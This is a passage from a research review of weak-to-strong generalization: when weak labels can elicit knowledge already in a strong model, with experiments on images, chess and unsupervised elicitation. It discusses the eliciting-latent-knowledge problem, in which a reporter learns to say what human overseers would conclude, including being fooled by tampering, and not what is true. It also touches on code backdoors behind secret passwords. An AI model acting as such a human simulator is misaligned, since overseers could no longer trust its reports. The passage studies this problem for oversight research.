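| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.578 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.415 |

With 10,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain either gain. The more capable network, ViT-B/8, gained more points but recovered a smaller share of a much wider gap.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, repeated the experiment with AlexNet and the ViT-B/8. Averaged over ten runs, the supervisor scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling model 74.5%, which gives a PGR of about 0.61. They tuned the learning rate and training length, whereas Burns and colleagues reported a single schedule of five passes through the data. The same pair of models can therefore have a PGR of 0.4 or 0.6 depending on such details, which makes PGRs harder to compare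 between tasks.

These results show that a student can beat its supervisor without leaked answers, and that the gain can be large. For comparison, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks with ordinary finetuning. The results don't rule out inflation on the language tasks, because the tasks and models differ too much for the two PGRs to be compared directly.

### Why unlabelled photographs were enough

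Burns and colleagues conclude that the experiment does not have the leakage problem. No labels leaked, but the photographs contained a good deal of information about the task. DINO's training images probably come from ImageNet, and people chose those images because each showed something from one of the 1,000 categories. A network that learns to group similar pictures will put many of the zebras together without the label "zebra". The probe then mostly has to match labels to existing groups.

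AlexNet's labels are good enough to teach the probe the name of a group of pictures. If 23 of 40 zebra pictures are labelled "zebra" and the other 17 labels are scattered over a dozen categories, the probe will learn to call the whole group zebras, including the pictures AlexNet got wrong. It would fail on a category where AlexNet gave one wrong label more often than the right one. Charikar and colleagues' theorem about students with frozen features describes a similar situation.

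ImageNet is a favourable case for a student trained without labels because most of its categories are kinds of object that look different. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compares DINO with CLIP, a method that learns from pictures and their captions, using the same architecture and the same 10 million images for both. Linear probes on the two networks did about equally well on ImageNet, but CLIP was far better at telling car models apart. Captions helped most with a distinction that people make by name and that is hard to see without practice. A DINO student might have much more trouble with such a task, although the comparison used correct labels, not weak ones.

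### Other students without labels

In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested several students that had seen no labels before training. In most of their experiments, the student learned from both correct labels and the supervisor's labels, so those results are limited evidence about weak supervision alone. In a few, it learned only from the supervisor's labels.

One of these students was a ViT-B that had learned from ImageNet's training images by filling in hidden parts of each picture. Its supervisor, a ResNet-50, scored 80.4%. The student reached 82.3% with a standard training method and 83.5% when trained on correct labels (the ceiling), so its PGR was about 0.62. The researchers also had the same student identify 8,142 species of plants, animals and other organisms in the iNaturalist dataset. The supervisor scored about 67.4%, the student 71.6% and the ceiling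 model 75.3%, for a PGR of about 0.53. The second result is more interesting for leakage because the student's pretraining had used neither iNaturalist's labels nor its photographs.

They also trained students from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories, so pretraining could not have leaked the answers. With the same standard method, these students still beat their supervisors, with PGRs from about 0.48 to 0.84 across five pairs of models. The proofs for students without pretraining allow for this.

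However, correct answers could have reached these students through the supervisor. CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, so supervisor and student very likely trained on the same ones. A supervisor that has learned the correct labels of those images will label them more accurately than its test score suggests, and a student trained on those labels will look better than it should. The same problem would affect the ImageNet and iNaturalist results if the supervisors labelled images they had trained on. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by having AlexNet label the validation images.

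### Students that had read captions

CLIP's pretraining, by contrast, did include a form of human supervision. CLIP trains an image network and a text network to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, and many of the captions name the object in the picture.

Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, used CLIP as the student and an ordinary image classifier as the supervisor. The task was to sort pictures in six styles into 345 categories. The table gives accuracy in percent for three ways of training on the weak labels. The first trained a plain probe on the supervisor's probabilities. The second added the confidence loss by Burns and colleagues. The third ran the words "a photo of a" and each category's name through CLIP's text network to get a starting point for that category, then adjusted it on the weak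 labels.

| Pictures | Supervisor | Plain probe | Confidence loss | Started from names | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.2 | 70.7 | 67.4 | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| Infographics | 31.7 | 35.8 | 18.4 | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| Paintings | 67.9 | 68.3 | 66.9 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| Doodles | 46.7 | 48.2 | 30.6 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| Photographs | 85.1 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Sketches | 52.3 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 64.0 | 66.6 |

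The plain probe beat the supervisor on five of the six styles, though often only slightly. A probe trained on the supervisor's single best answer for each picture, without its probabilities, did worse than the supervisor on five of the six, partly because the supervisor was already close to the ceiling. With weaker supervisors on clip art, the same kind of probe did much better, reaching 62.2% when its supervisor scored 51.3%.

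Starting from the category names raised the PGR from about 0.21 to 0.75 on infographics and from about 0.53 to 0.82 on sketches. The student, the pictures and the weak labels were the same, so the improvement came mostly from what CLIP had learned about those names from captions. Burns and colleagues worried about this kind of help, although here it came from familiarity with the concepts and not necessarily from having seen the test pictures.

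Doodles are the exception. Li and colleagues note that CLIP recognises them poorly without further training, which suggests that its training data contained few pictures like them. Starting from the names gave no advantage on doodles, as one would expect if CLIP had learned little about them from captions. The plain probe still beat the supervisor, but by only 1.5 points.

The confidence loss did worse than the plain probe on five of the six styles. It fell furthest behind on the two where the supervisor was weakest, and there the student ended up far below its supervisor. A new probe starts untrained, so reinforcing its early answers can entrench mistakes. DINO probes also start untrained, and when Jeon and colleagues repeated the DINO experiment, the loss raised the PGR only from 0.61 to 0.68. On the language tasks, it had raised the largest students' PGR from 0.25 to nearly 0.8. A plausible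 reason for the larger gain is that those students already had good answers to reinforce, whether from leakage or general knowledge. But their supervisors were also much weaker relative to them, and this loss helps most when the gap is wide.

### Wildlife cameras, tissue slides and satellite images

Jeon and colleagues also gave the DINO student three tasks further from ordinary photographs of objects: identifying animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, detecting tumours in tissue slides, and classifying buildings and land use in satellite images. For each task, AlexNet was trained on pictures from one set of cameras, hospitals or years, then labelled pictures from another. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the ImageNet result for comparison.

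| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 |

The average PGR on the three new tasks was 0.02. The ceilings on the first two were very high, so a probe trained on correct labels could find nearly everything it needed in DINO's features. The weak labels elicited hardly any of it. On its face, this supports the intuition that knowledge is harder to elicit when it never appeared as worked examples.

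The supervisor's mistakes may also explain the failure. AlexNet was labelling unfamiliar pictures, and a supervisor doing that tends to make consistent mistakes, such as confusing a species with the background at a particular camera. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that such mistakes alone can be enough to cause the failure. The researchers had AlexNet label ImageNet pictures altered in 19 ways, after training it on clean ones. The student had done well on the same categories before, but it fell below its supervisor on 11 of the 19 alterations. Without a supervisor trained on the same cameras and hospitals that it labelled, one can't tell how much of the failure on the new tasks was due to the supervisor and how much to the student.

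The researchers ran similar tests on language models, whose pretraining data surely included many product reviews. When predicting ratings by unfamiliar reviewers, students recovered between 0.11 and 0.50 of the gap. This PGR is much higher than 0.02, mainly because the gaps were much smaller. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 to 4.6 points, not very different from the 3 points on wildlife cameras. Combining several supervisors, with more weight on the reliable ones, raised the average PGR for the three image tasks to 0.19 at most.

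### Chess models trained on weak players

A mislabelled photograph of a zebra still shows a zebra, so a model faces a harder test when it learns only from poor demonstrations. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to play chess from transcripts of games by low-rated players. It sometimes played better than every player in its training data.

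They prove that low-temperature sampling can make this possible, and back up the proof with experiments. A model trained on games gives each possible move a probability. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how strongly it favours the likelier ones:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model learned for move $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability that it plays it. Suppose that weak players find the best move in some position 40% of the time, and otherwise choose among four bad moves, 15% each. At a temperature of 1, the model imitates them and plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared before rescaling, and the best move comes up 64% of the time. At 0.25 it comes up 93% of the time. Each player errs often, but their errors differ, so the best move is still the most popular one.

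The same averaging happens when a probe learns from AlexNet's scattered mistakes, and it has the same weakness. If 50% of weak players fall into a trap and 30% find the best move, lowering the temperature of a model trained on their games makes it fall into the trap more often. Averaging can therefore make a model better than any of its teachers, but it can't correct a mistake that is more common among them than the right answer.

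The chess model can't have copied strong play, because there was none in its data. But the experiment differs from weak-to-strong training, since it has no separate supervisor and the student has no knowledge beyond the games. GPT-4's pretraining data did contain games by good club players, yet the GPT-4 students recovered little of the performance gap on chess puzzles when trained by the smallest supervisors. The chess model's results show that better moves can be recovered from weak play, but not how easily weak labels elicit a skill that a model already has.

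### Labels newer than the text, and invented data

For language models, the closest equivalent to DINO is a student whose training text is older than the labels, like the Pythia models that Yao and colleagues tested. Their method was also similar. They froze the network and trained only a linear layer on top, for one pass through the weak labels. But people often write about what they find helpful or harmful, so these students had a far better chance of learning these concepts in pretraining than DINO had of learning category names.

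Synthetic data can rule out pretraining leakage. In a simulation by Oh and colleagues, each example was a set of numbers, and random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space determined the correct answer, so no existing text or picture could have contained them. The supervisor learned from 5,000 correct labels, and the student, which had no pretraining, learned only from the supervisor's labels. With 75 weak labels, the student reproduced all of them but was about as accurate as its supervisor on new examples. With 2,000 weak labels, it was more accurate than the supervisor.

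Yao and colleagues added a pretraining stage to an invented task. Their student first found the direction along which unlabelled data varied most, then trained for 30 steps on weak labels. It beat its supervisor only when that direction was close enough to the one that determined the correct answers. When the two directions were identical, the student's error was almost zero, and when they were unrelated, it ended up no closer to the truth than a random starting point. No answers leaked in any of these runs, so the outcome depended on how much the unlabelled data revealed about the task. The researchers set that amount themselves, whereas in ImageNet it was high because people had collected clear pictures of things they could recognise.

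## Arguments about whether superhuman tasks have answers inside pretrained models

In all the experiments described so far, people, chess engines or the researchers' own equations could supply the correct answers. A superhuman task is one whose answers no person can reliably judge. On such a task, a weak supervisor can draw out the right answer only if the student has it, and that depends on how the answer could have got into the model.

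### Four origins of an answer

Data can record answers that people cannot judge for themselves. A reader has little to go on when guessing whether a man or a woman wrote an unsigned film review, but the web contains many signed reviews, so a model that learns to predict text can pick up which habits of style go with which names. Similarly, nobody can be sure in advance how a survey experiment will come out, but the result is published afterwards. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models descriptions of two versions of such an experiment and asked which would produce the higher average response. If the result was online before the model's training text ended, the model may simply remember it, so a "forecast" of an old event can be ordinary contamination.

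Other answers can be derived from what the model has learned. A new proof is the clearest example, since the pretraining text may contain all the definitions and methods it needs but not the proof itself. The physicists Strominger, Skinner and Guevara had a complicated formula for certain interactions between gluons, the particles that hold an atomic nucleus together, and could not simplify it. ChatGPT couldn't either when they tried it in spring 2025, but Strominger told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the latest model was "a whole new ballgame". If a simple version of the formula exists, it follows from the complicated one, so a model that is good enough at algebra could derive it although nobody had written it down.

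A model can also learn answers by practice with feedback. A chess program that plays against itself gets feedback from the rules, which determine who won, and it can become better than any person without seeing a human game. Burns and colleagues expect that future systems may acquire some of their most important abilities this way. There would be no pretraining leakage in such cases. But the chess program has learned a way of choosing moves, which may contain nothing that corresponds to an explanation of why a move is good.

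Finally, the answer may be nowhere in the model. If a message has been properly encrypted and the model doesn't have the key, training on labels won't recover the original text, though the model will still reply if asked. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that gave fluent, grammatical answers about things missing from its training text, including an explanation of Bitcoin in terms of jade rituals of the Zhou dynasty. A supervisor who had never heard of Bitcoin could not tell this from a good answer. In a weak-to-strong experiment on a task whose answers are not in the model, the strong ceiling would be no better than guessing, so there would be no gap to recover.

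The line between answers a model can derive and answers it lacks depends on the model. One way to study it is to train a model on old text and test it on later discoveries. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, which contains no computer programs. They gave it some example Python functions and 100 attempts at each new problem. Its only correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best one, the model had the encoder for a cipher that shifts each letter forward by five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

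The model can't have remembered that solution, but the derivation is very small. Success rose slowly with model size, and talkie is small by current standards, so the result is closer to a lower bound on what the largest models could derive than to an estimate of it.

Keeping later information out of a corpus of old text is also hard. Talkie had learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, which Levine and colleagues attribute to imperfect filtering. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several such models on events after their cutoff dates. At most 0.1% of the events had leaked by a strict criterion, and at most 0.9% by a looser one.

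With current models, it is harder to tell derivation from memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival scientific explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when the names were visible, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when everything was renamed. Relativity was the exception, because its formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

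The model probably relied on memorized history of science in the historical cases. But two of the five pairs were controls that the researchers had made up, with no history to memorize, and the score on those also fell, from 83% to 25%. Some of the loss must therefore come from removing words whose meaning was useful.

Some researchers think there is a limit to what models can derive, and that larger models will not remove it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) gives the example of Max Planck, who proposed that energy is exchanged in discrete amounts, an assumption with no place in classical mechanics. On this view, certain discoveries change the set of possible explanations and cannot be reached by generalising from data or deducing from known rules. If so, a model trained only on earlier science would lack some of the most valuable superhuman answers. However, this argument is based on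 the history of physics, and nobody has measured where such a limit would lie.

### What people believe and what is true

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people mostly write what they believe. Suppose a language model had trained on everything published up to 1890. Its training data would include many confident accounts of the aether, the substance physicists believed carried light, and a few reports of the 1887 Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. To predict the next page of a physics journal, the model would need to have learned what physicists believed about the aether. The fact that there is no aether would hardly help, except perhaps in predicting a few measurements.

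A model pretrained on text from before 1890 would probably represent prominently the belief that light travels through the aether. The truth might be in the model only as something that could be worked out, with difficulty, from the measurements of the time. A supervisor from 1890 would label the belief as true, and the most prominent pattern in the student would agree with the label. In the mathematical model by Yao and colleagues, weak supervision works if the correct concept is close to the most prominent pattern in the unlabelled data, but here that pattern is the mistake. Some things that people believe today must be mistaken in the same way, and nobody knows which.

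The second part of the pessimistic case applies even if the model represents the truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. One part of it, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the cameras will show. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras so that they still show it. To predict this correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. The system's owners want to know whether the diamond is still in the room, so they train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. They can only provide training labels for situations they understand.

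Two quite different reporters would fit those labels:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

The two reporters agree whenever people judge correctly, so training on correct labels gives no reason to prefer either. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes. The reporters disagree when a plan is clever enough to fool people, which is when the owners need the answer.

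Christiano and colleagues then propose fixes to the training and look for a way each could fail. More knowledgeable labellers don't solve the problem, because the reporter can simulate a more knowledgeable person. Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms, the dictionary entry for "there are two people in the room" could be very long, and it gets longer as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point the simulator becomes simpler than the translator.

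They also consider checking whether the reporter's answers are consistent across many situations, but describe how a bad reporter might learn to look consistent. A later proposal would reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the simulator's answers depend only on what a person would see. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give the counterexample that the reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories a person would find plausible.

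A language model is an awkward case because it has practised simulating humans throughout pretraining. Christiano and colleagues expect it to become less and less clear whether such a model's words express what it has worked out or predict what a person would say. A 2025 essay also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* discusses the experiments by Burns and colleagues. It argues that if weak labels steer the student towards the closest thing in its pretraining data, the best result they can bring out is roughly the best human performance in that data. Superhuman results would need another explanation, such as that the network's architecture generally extrapolates well. The essay accepts that this is possible but argues that it weakens the case for weak supervision.

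Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method once they can describe one plausible way it could fail. This is a reasonable standard for a safety method, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. They don't claim that it usually would, and they wrote in 2021 that there was not yet much reason to think the problem couldn't be solved. They also assume that the predictor has the answer, so their argument doesn't help us decide whether a given answer is recorded, derivable or absent.

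### Supervision that only has to elicit

Burns and colleagues argue that, intuitively, a model that can generate complicated code should also know whether that code follows the user's instructions. On this view, even a supervisor that is often wrong can elicit this knowledge, because the model already has it.

A pretrained model that can write code may not be able to judge it. It writes code like people do, bugs included, and could produce a bug without representing it as one. But code on the web often comes with test results, bug reports and complaints. A model that could tell good code from bad would predict all of these better, so pretraining gives it some incentive to learn the difference. This is the best argument for the optimistic view, because it explains why a text predictor would represent whether something works, and not only what people think of it.

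There is some evidence that models represent what is true separately from what they say. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), which extends work by Christiano and colleagues, looks for patterns in a model's activations that point to the truth even when its output is false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as Darwin and 14 other historical characters, and trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal features. On a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 its average for true ones, finetuning raised the score of false claims the character would have believed by only 0.05. For example, the model said, as Darwin would have, that the aether transmits light, but its internal representation of that claim hardly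 changed.

This is encouraging because it means a model can represent a person's belief and the modern view of the same question separately. But the "true" statements here are ones that people today agree on. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text, so the experiment can't show what a model represents where the modern view is wrong. One of their results is even evidence against the separation. After finetuning, the outdated beliefs scored 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average false statement. Perhaps these falsehoods were just subtler than the ones that set the scale, or perhaps a statement scores higher when many people have believed it.

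Smolin and Wilder's work supports the idea that there is something definite to elicit. They put each of 500 cases to a model in 16 ways, asking for a probability, a choice, or a bet at stated odds, and did this for medical screening, a game of hidden roles and the survey experiments. They then estimated a single degree of belief from some of a model's replies to a case and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked two replies correctly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. So a capable model seems to act on one belief per question, however someone asks. That belief could still be wrong, and a model that always reported what experts would expect would be just as consistent.

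The optimistic case is strongest for the questions that matter most for safety. Burns and colleagues list four that they would want a superhuman model to answer:

1. Does an AI system's behaviour put human lives or well-being at risk?
2. Is a given statement true?
3. Does the behaviour follow the user's instructions?
4. Does some code have security vulnerabilities or backdoors?

A person may be unable to answer any of these questions about a particular system but still understand them, because they involve concepts (harm, truth, permission) that people have used for centuries. Burns and colleagues also assume that the first models to need this treatment will be only moderately superhuman, so the concepts wouldn't have to apply to cases very different from familiar ones.

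This argument relies on pretraining leakage of grade (d), the bare human concept, because the student has a usable concept of harm from reading about harm. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of assumptions. They assume that a concept such as honesty will be natural to a future model, and that the model will extend it to new cases as we would if we understood everything the model understands.

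If companies keep pretraining their systems on human text, a superhuman system will have the same concepts as the students in the experiments. The students therefore had no unfair advantage, and this kind of leakage should not count against the experiments the way a copied answer key would. The advantage would be unfair only if future systems learned mainly from something else, such as games or raw sensor data. The DINO students' poor results on tissue slides may be a warning about that case, since nothing in their pretraining had marked tumours as something people care about.

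Having the concept of harm is not enough, because a model that has read about harm has also read what people consider harmful, and the two match on most examples. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes weak-to-strong generalization as accepting a flawed training signal and changing the training setup so that the model generalises well from it. It also cites Christiano and colleagues for the point that better human signals may not suffice. The two sides therefore agree that labels alone don't determine which answer a model will give where people are wrong. They disagree about whether training tends by default to favour the correct answer or the one people would give, and there is little evidence on this for questions whose answers people don't know.

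### A million lines of code

Suppose a model has written a million lines of code and its users want to know whether the program is safe to run. No person can read and understand all of it. The question of whether it is safe combines several questions, and their answers are in different places.

| Part of the question | Where an answer could come from |
|---|---|
| Does it contain a well-known type of flaw, such as passing a stranger's text straight into a database command? | Text: programmers have described and explained such flaws many times |
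| Does it do what the user asked? | Derivable, with text supplying what the request means |
| Can private data reach the internet by any route? | Derivable from the code, possibly through thousands of steps |
| Could an attacker break it in a way nobody has published? | Practice at breaking programs, and partly derivable |
| Could some pattern of use corrupt the memory through a physical effect that nobody has described? | Nowhere, if the model has learned only from text |
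| What does an encrypted file do, if the program unlocks it when someone types a secret password? | Nowhere, unless the model has the password |
| Is the remaining risk worth taking? | The people who bear it |

The student is best placed to find well-known flaws. It has never seen this program, but it has seen the same mistakes in other programs, along with people's explanations of why they are mistakes. This is the same kind of task as those in the weak-to-strong experiments, so their results should carry over reasonably well. A person could also find each of these flaws if shown the right page, so the task is superhuman only in the amount of reading it requires.

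Tracing where private data goes in a program is different, because the answer may depend on a chain of functions that no person would follow to the end. The student may know what each function does and still fail to work out what they do together. Researchers could check whether a model follows the chain by using the method from *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* and replacing every name in the program with a meaningless one. A function called "remove_private_data" may not remove any private data, so a model that relies on the name could be wrong. If the model's verdict changes when the function is renamed "f17", the verdict depended on the name.

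One argument is that if a model can write code, it must know whether that code follows instructions. This is fairly convincing, because the model had the user's request in view while it wrote, and everything in the code was meant to serve that request. The argument is weaker for security, because programmers introduce most security flaws without noticing them, and a model that learned from their code can do the same. Writing a program gives the model no special knowledge of a flaw it never represented.

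For the last three parts of the table, there is no answer in the model to elicit, but this doesn't always prevent a correct verdict. A person who finds that a program unlocks and runs a hidden file when someone types a secret password can judge the program unsafe to run, by any ordinary standard, without knowing what is in the file. That verdict depends only on the human concept of "unsafe", which the student has learned from text. The unknown physical effect is much harder to judge, because nothing in the code would look suspicious. Christiano and colleagues use almost the same case, an attack that corrupts memory through a fact about transistors that people don't know.

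Now suppose that the users train the student on the verdicts of human reviewers who have judged 1,000 short programs. Fifty of these programs contain a type of flaw that reviewers always overlook, and the reviewers label all 50 safe. Training then favors reporting what a reviewer would say, which matches every label, over reporting the truth, which contradicts 50 of them. This effect depends on the mistakes being predictable. In the SciQ test by Burns and colleagues, the student overcame random errors but not the ones it could reproduce.

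Christiano and colleagues suggest taking labels from someone who knows more than the reviewer. A person hides a flaw in a program and labels the program unsafe, whether or not a reviewer would notice. In their example, a person could think of 100 software vulnerabilities. The person planting the flaw uses number 9, while the reviewer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. Training on these labels penalizes a student that simulates the reviewer. But a student that simulates a person patient enough to check all 100 will fit the labels perfectly, and it will still judge a program safe if no person could have thought of its flaw.

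Unlike the diamond in the vault, code can be run on a computer. If an attack on a program works, the program is unsafe, whatever anyone thinks of it. Labels from successful attacks can therefore go beyond human judgement, and a student trained on them would learn by practice with feedback. But attacks can only show that a program is unsafe, because no number of failed attacks shows that it is safe. A formal proof can show that a program has a particular property, but people have to state the property first, and they can only rule out dangers they have thought of. For most programs, the label "safe" would still mean that nobody had found anything wrong.

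## Experiments on tasks where models exceed people

One way to look for answers that a model holds but people can't judge is to train it without human supervision. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) does this, and describes its approach as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervisor. One of its tasks is to tell from a blog post whether a man or a woman wrote it, which language models do much better than people.

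### Labels that a model writes for itself

The method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts from examples without labels, such as 2,560 solutions to school maths problems that the model has to mark as correct or incorrect. It looks for a set of labels in which the pretrained model can easily predict each label from all the others, and in which no two labels contradict each other. If two solutions to the same problem end in different numbers, for instance, they can't both be correct. The score for a labelled set $D$ is

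$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) - I(D)$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its label, $I(D)$ the count of contradictions and $\alpha$ a weight, usually 50. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It picks a few examples, typically eight, and labels them at random.
2. It picks another example, puts the labelled ones in the prompt, and takes the label that the model finds more probable.
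3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it compares the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount $\Delta$, it keeps the change only with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks over time, so the search becomes stricter.
5. After many rounds of steps 2 to 4, the researchers finetune the model on the finished labels or put them in its prompt.

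Step 3 is necessary because the score penalizes contradictions only lightly. When $\alpha$ is 50, raising the probability of a single label from 0.6 to 0.9 adds about 20 points, while a contradictory pair subtracts 2.

An example from the paper shows where the right labels come from. It uses the statement "lying is more harmless than honesty", its reverse, and a similar pair comparing cheating on software tests with writing correct code. The four statements can be marked true or false in 16 ways, four of which are free of contradictions. Of these four, the model can most easily predict the labelling that favours both honesty and correct code, because it has learned from human text what "harmless" means. ICM therefore relies on the student having at least the basic human concept.

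The table gives accuracy in percent for the open Llama 3.1 models, using the 8-billion-parameter model for maths and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. The comparison labels are the benchmark's answer key, except on the chat task, where each label is one annotator's opinion.

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
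| Is an answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Which chat reply is better? (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Which blogger is a man? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

On chat replies, ICM did better than human labels, but the test key was a majority vote of four people. So the model predicted the majority better when it learned from its own labels than from those of one annotator per item.

TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, which makes it look more relevant to superhuman tasks, but the web also contains plenty of corrections. The consistency rule also leaked part of the answer key. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the rule forced answers with the same true label to get the same predicted label. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the proposed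 answers include London, Rome and Moscow, all false. A model that is sure about one of them automatically gets the others right. Wen's team found that removing the rule made accuracy only moderately worse, so the leak can't explain most of the result.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average it matched an assistant trained on Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. An earlier version of the study used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and according to the post announcing it, also called *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the unsupervised assistant beat the human-supervised one. Human labels therefore did relatively better with the stronger model, whereas one would expect them to do relatively worse if elicitation overtakes human supervision as models improve. However, two models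 are too few to establish a trend.

### Guessing a blogger's gender

For the gender task, the model reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picks the one more likely to be the man's. The correct answers come from the genders the bloggers reported. Wen's team hired five native speakers with long experience of reading and writing, who were right on 60% of 100 test examples. The standard error for a sample of that size is about 5 points, so they were barely better than guessing. The model reached about 80% with ICM labels or with correct ones.

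The researchers also put the annotators' labels for 48 training examples into the model's prompt, and the model did clearly worse than with ICM. This is the closest any of these studies came to a weak-to-strong experiment on a superhuman task with people as the weak supervisor. But there were few labels and only 53.8% of them were correct, which is close to chance, so the result is weak evidence about how the model would do with thousands of somewhat better labels.

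Llama could have learned the answers directly from its pretraining text. The test posts come from *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, which contains 681,288 posts by 19,320 bloggers, collected from blogger.com in August 2004. Each blog is a separate file whose name gives the blogger's gender and age, and the labelled posts are also available on Hugging Face. If the pretraining text included the files with their names, it included the test items with their answers. Even if it included only the original blogs, the blogger's profile may have been on the same page as the post.

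Wen and colleagues give four reasons to think contamination in general is unlikely. The Llama models scored close to chance on the three standard benchmarks before any elicitation. The researchers had changed the format of two of those benchmarks. Llama, unlike Qwen, doesn't gain from random rewards on maths. Claude's pretraining data did not include the dataset for the assistant. The last reason is the strongest, but it covers only that dataset. The first is weak because Kocyigit and Yildirim found that finetuning can restore an advantage that a model doesn't show beforehand. None of the four concerns the blogs in particular.

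Still, copied labels are probably not the main explanation. By 2007, a classifier trained on the same corpus was about 80% accurate, using words that men and women used at different rates. It had no pretraining, so the posts contain enough information to reach that score, although the classifier probably saw many posts by each blogger. A model that had memorised a large share of the bloggers' profiles should also have scored well above 80% after training on correct labels. Llama more likely learned from signed texts how men and women tend to write, so the answers still came from text.

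A cleaner test would use posts that people wrote after the model's training ended, and ask the writers privately for their gender.

It is also doubtful that the ability was latent. Wen's team measured about 65% before elicitation, but Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from the same model with a better prompt, compared with about 78% for prompts with correct labels. The model therefore showed nearly all of its ability when prompted well, which left little to elicit. The PGR would be misleading here, because with a human supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 78%, a student that ignored its supervisor and stayed at 75% would have a PGR of 15/18, or 0.83.

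### An invented preference

Wen's team also designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentions the sun, and defined that one as the better poem. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Llama learned about the sun in pretraining but had no information that this particular judge likes poems about it, so this experiment doesn't test a concept that is absent from pretraining. A weak supervisor could supply the missing information, because even labels that are right 70% of the time would favour the poems that mention the sun. ICM removes the supervisor's mistakes, but it also removes the supervisor's ability to indicate which task is meant.

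In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had models predict the values of different kinds of people. For kinds of people underrepresented in the pretraining data, a limited number of human labels helped more on the questions where the model was least certain than on arbitrary ones. So human labels still matter where pretraining offers little, and so does the choice of which questions to label.

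### Simpler methods and harder tests

Shrivastava and colleagues studied which parts of ICM account for its gains. Prompting with a few randomly labeled examples recovered 53 to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of prompting with many correct labels. A simple procedure that feeds the model's own predictions back as examples and removes contradictions recovered 83 to 100%. Most of ICM's gains on these benchmarks therefore require little more than showing the model the format and having it answer consistently.

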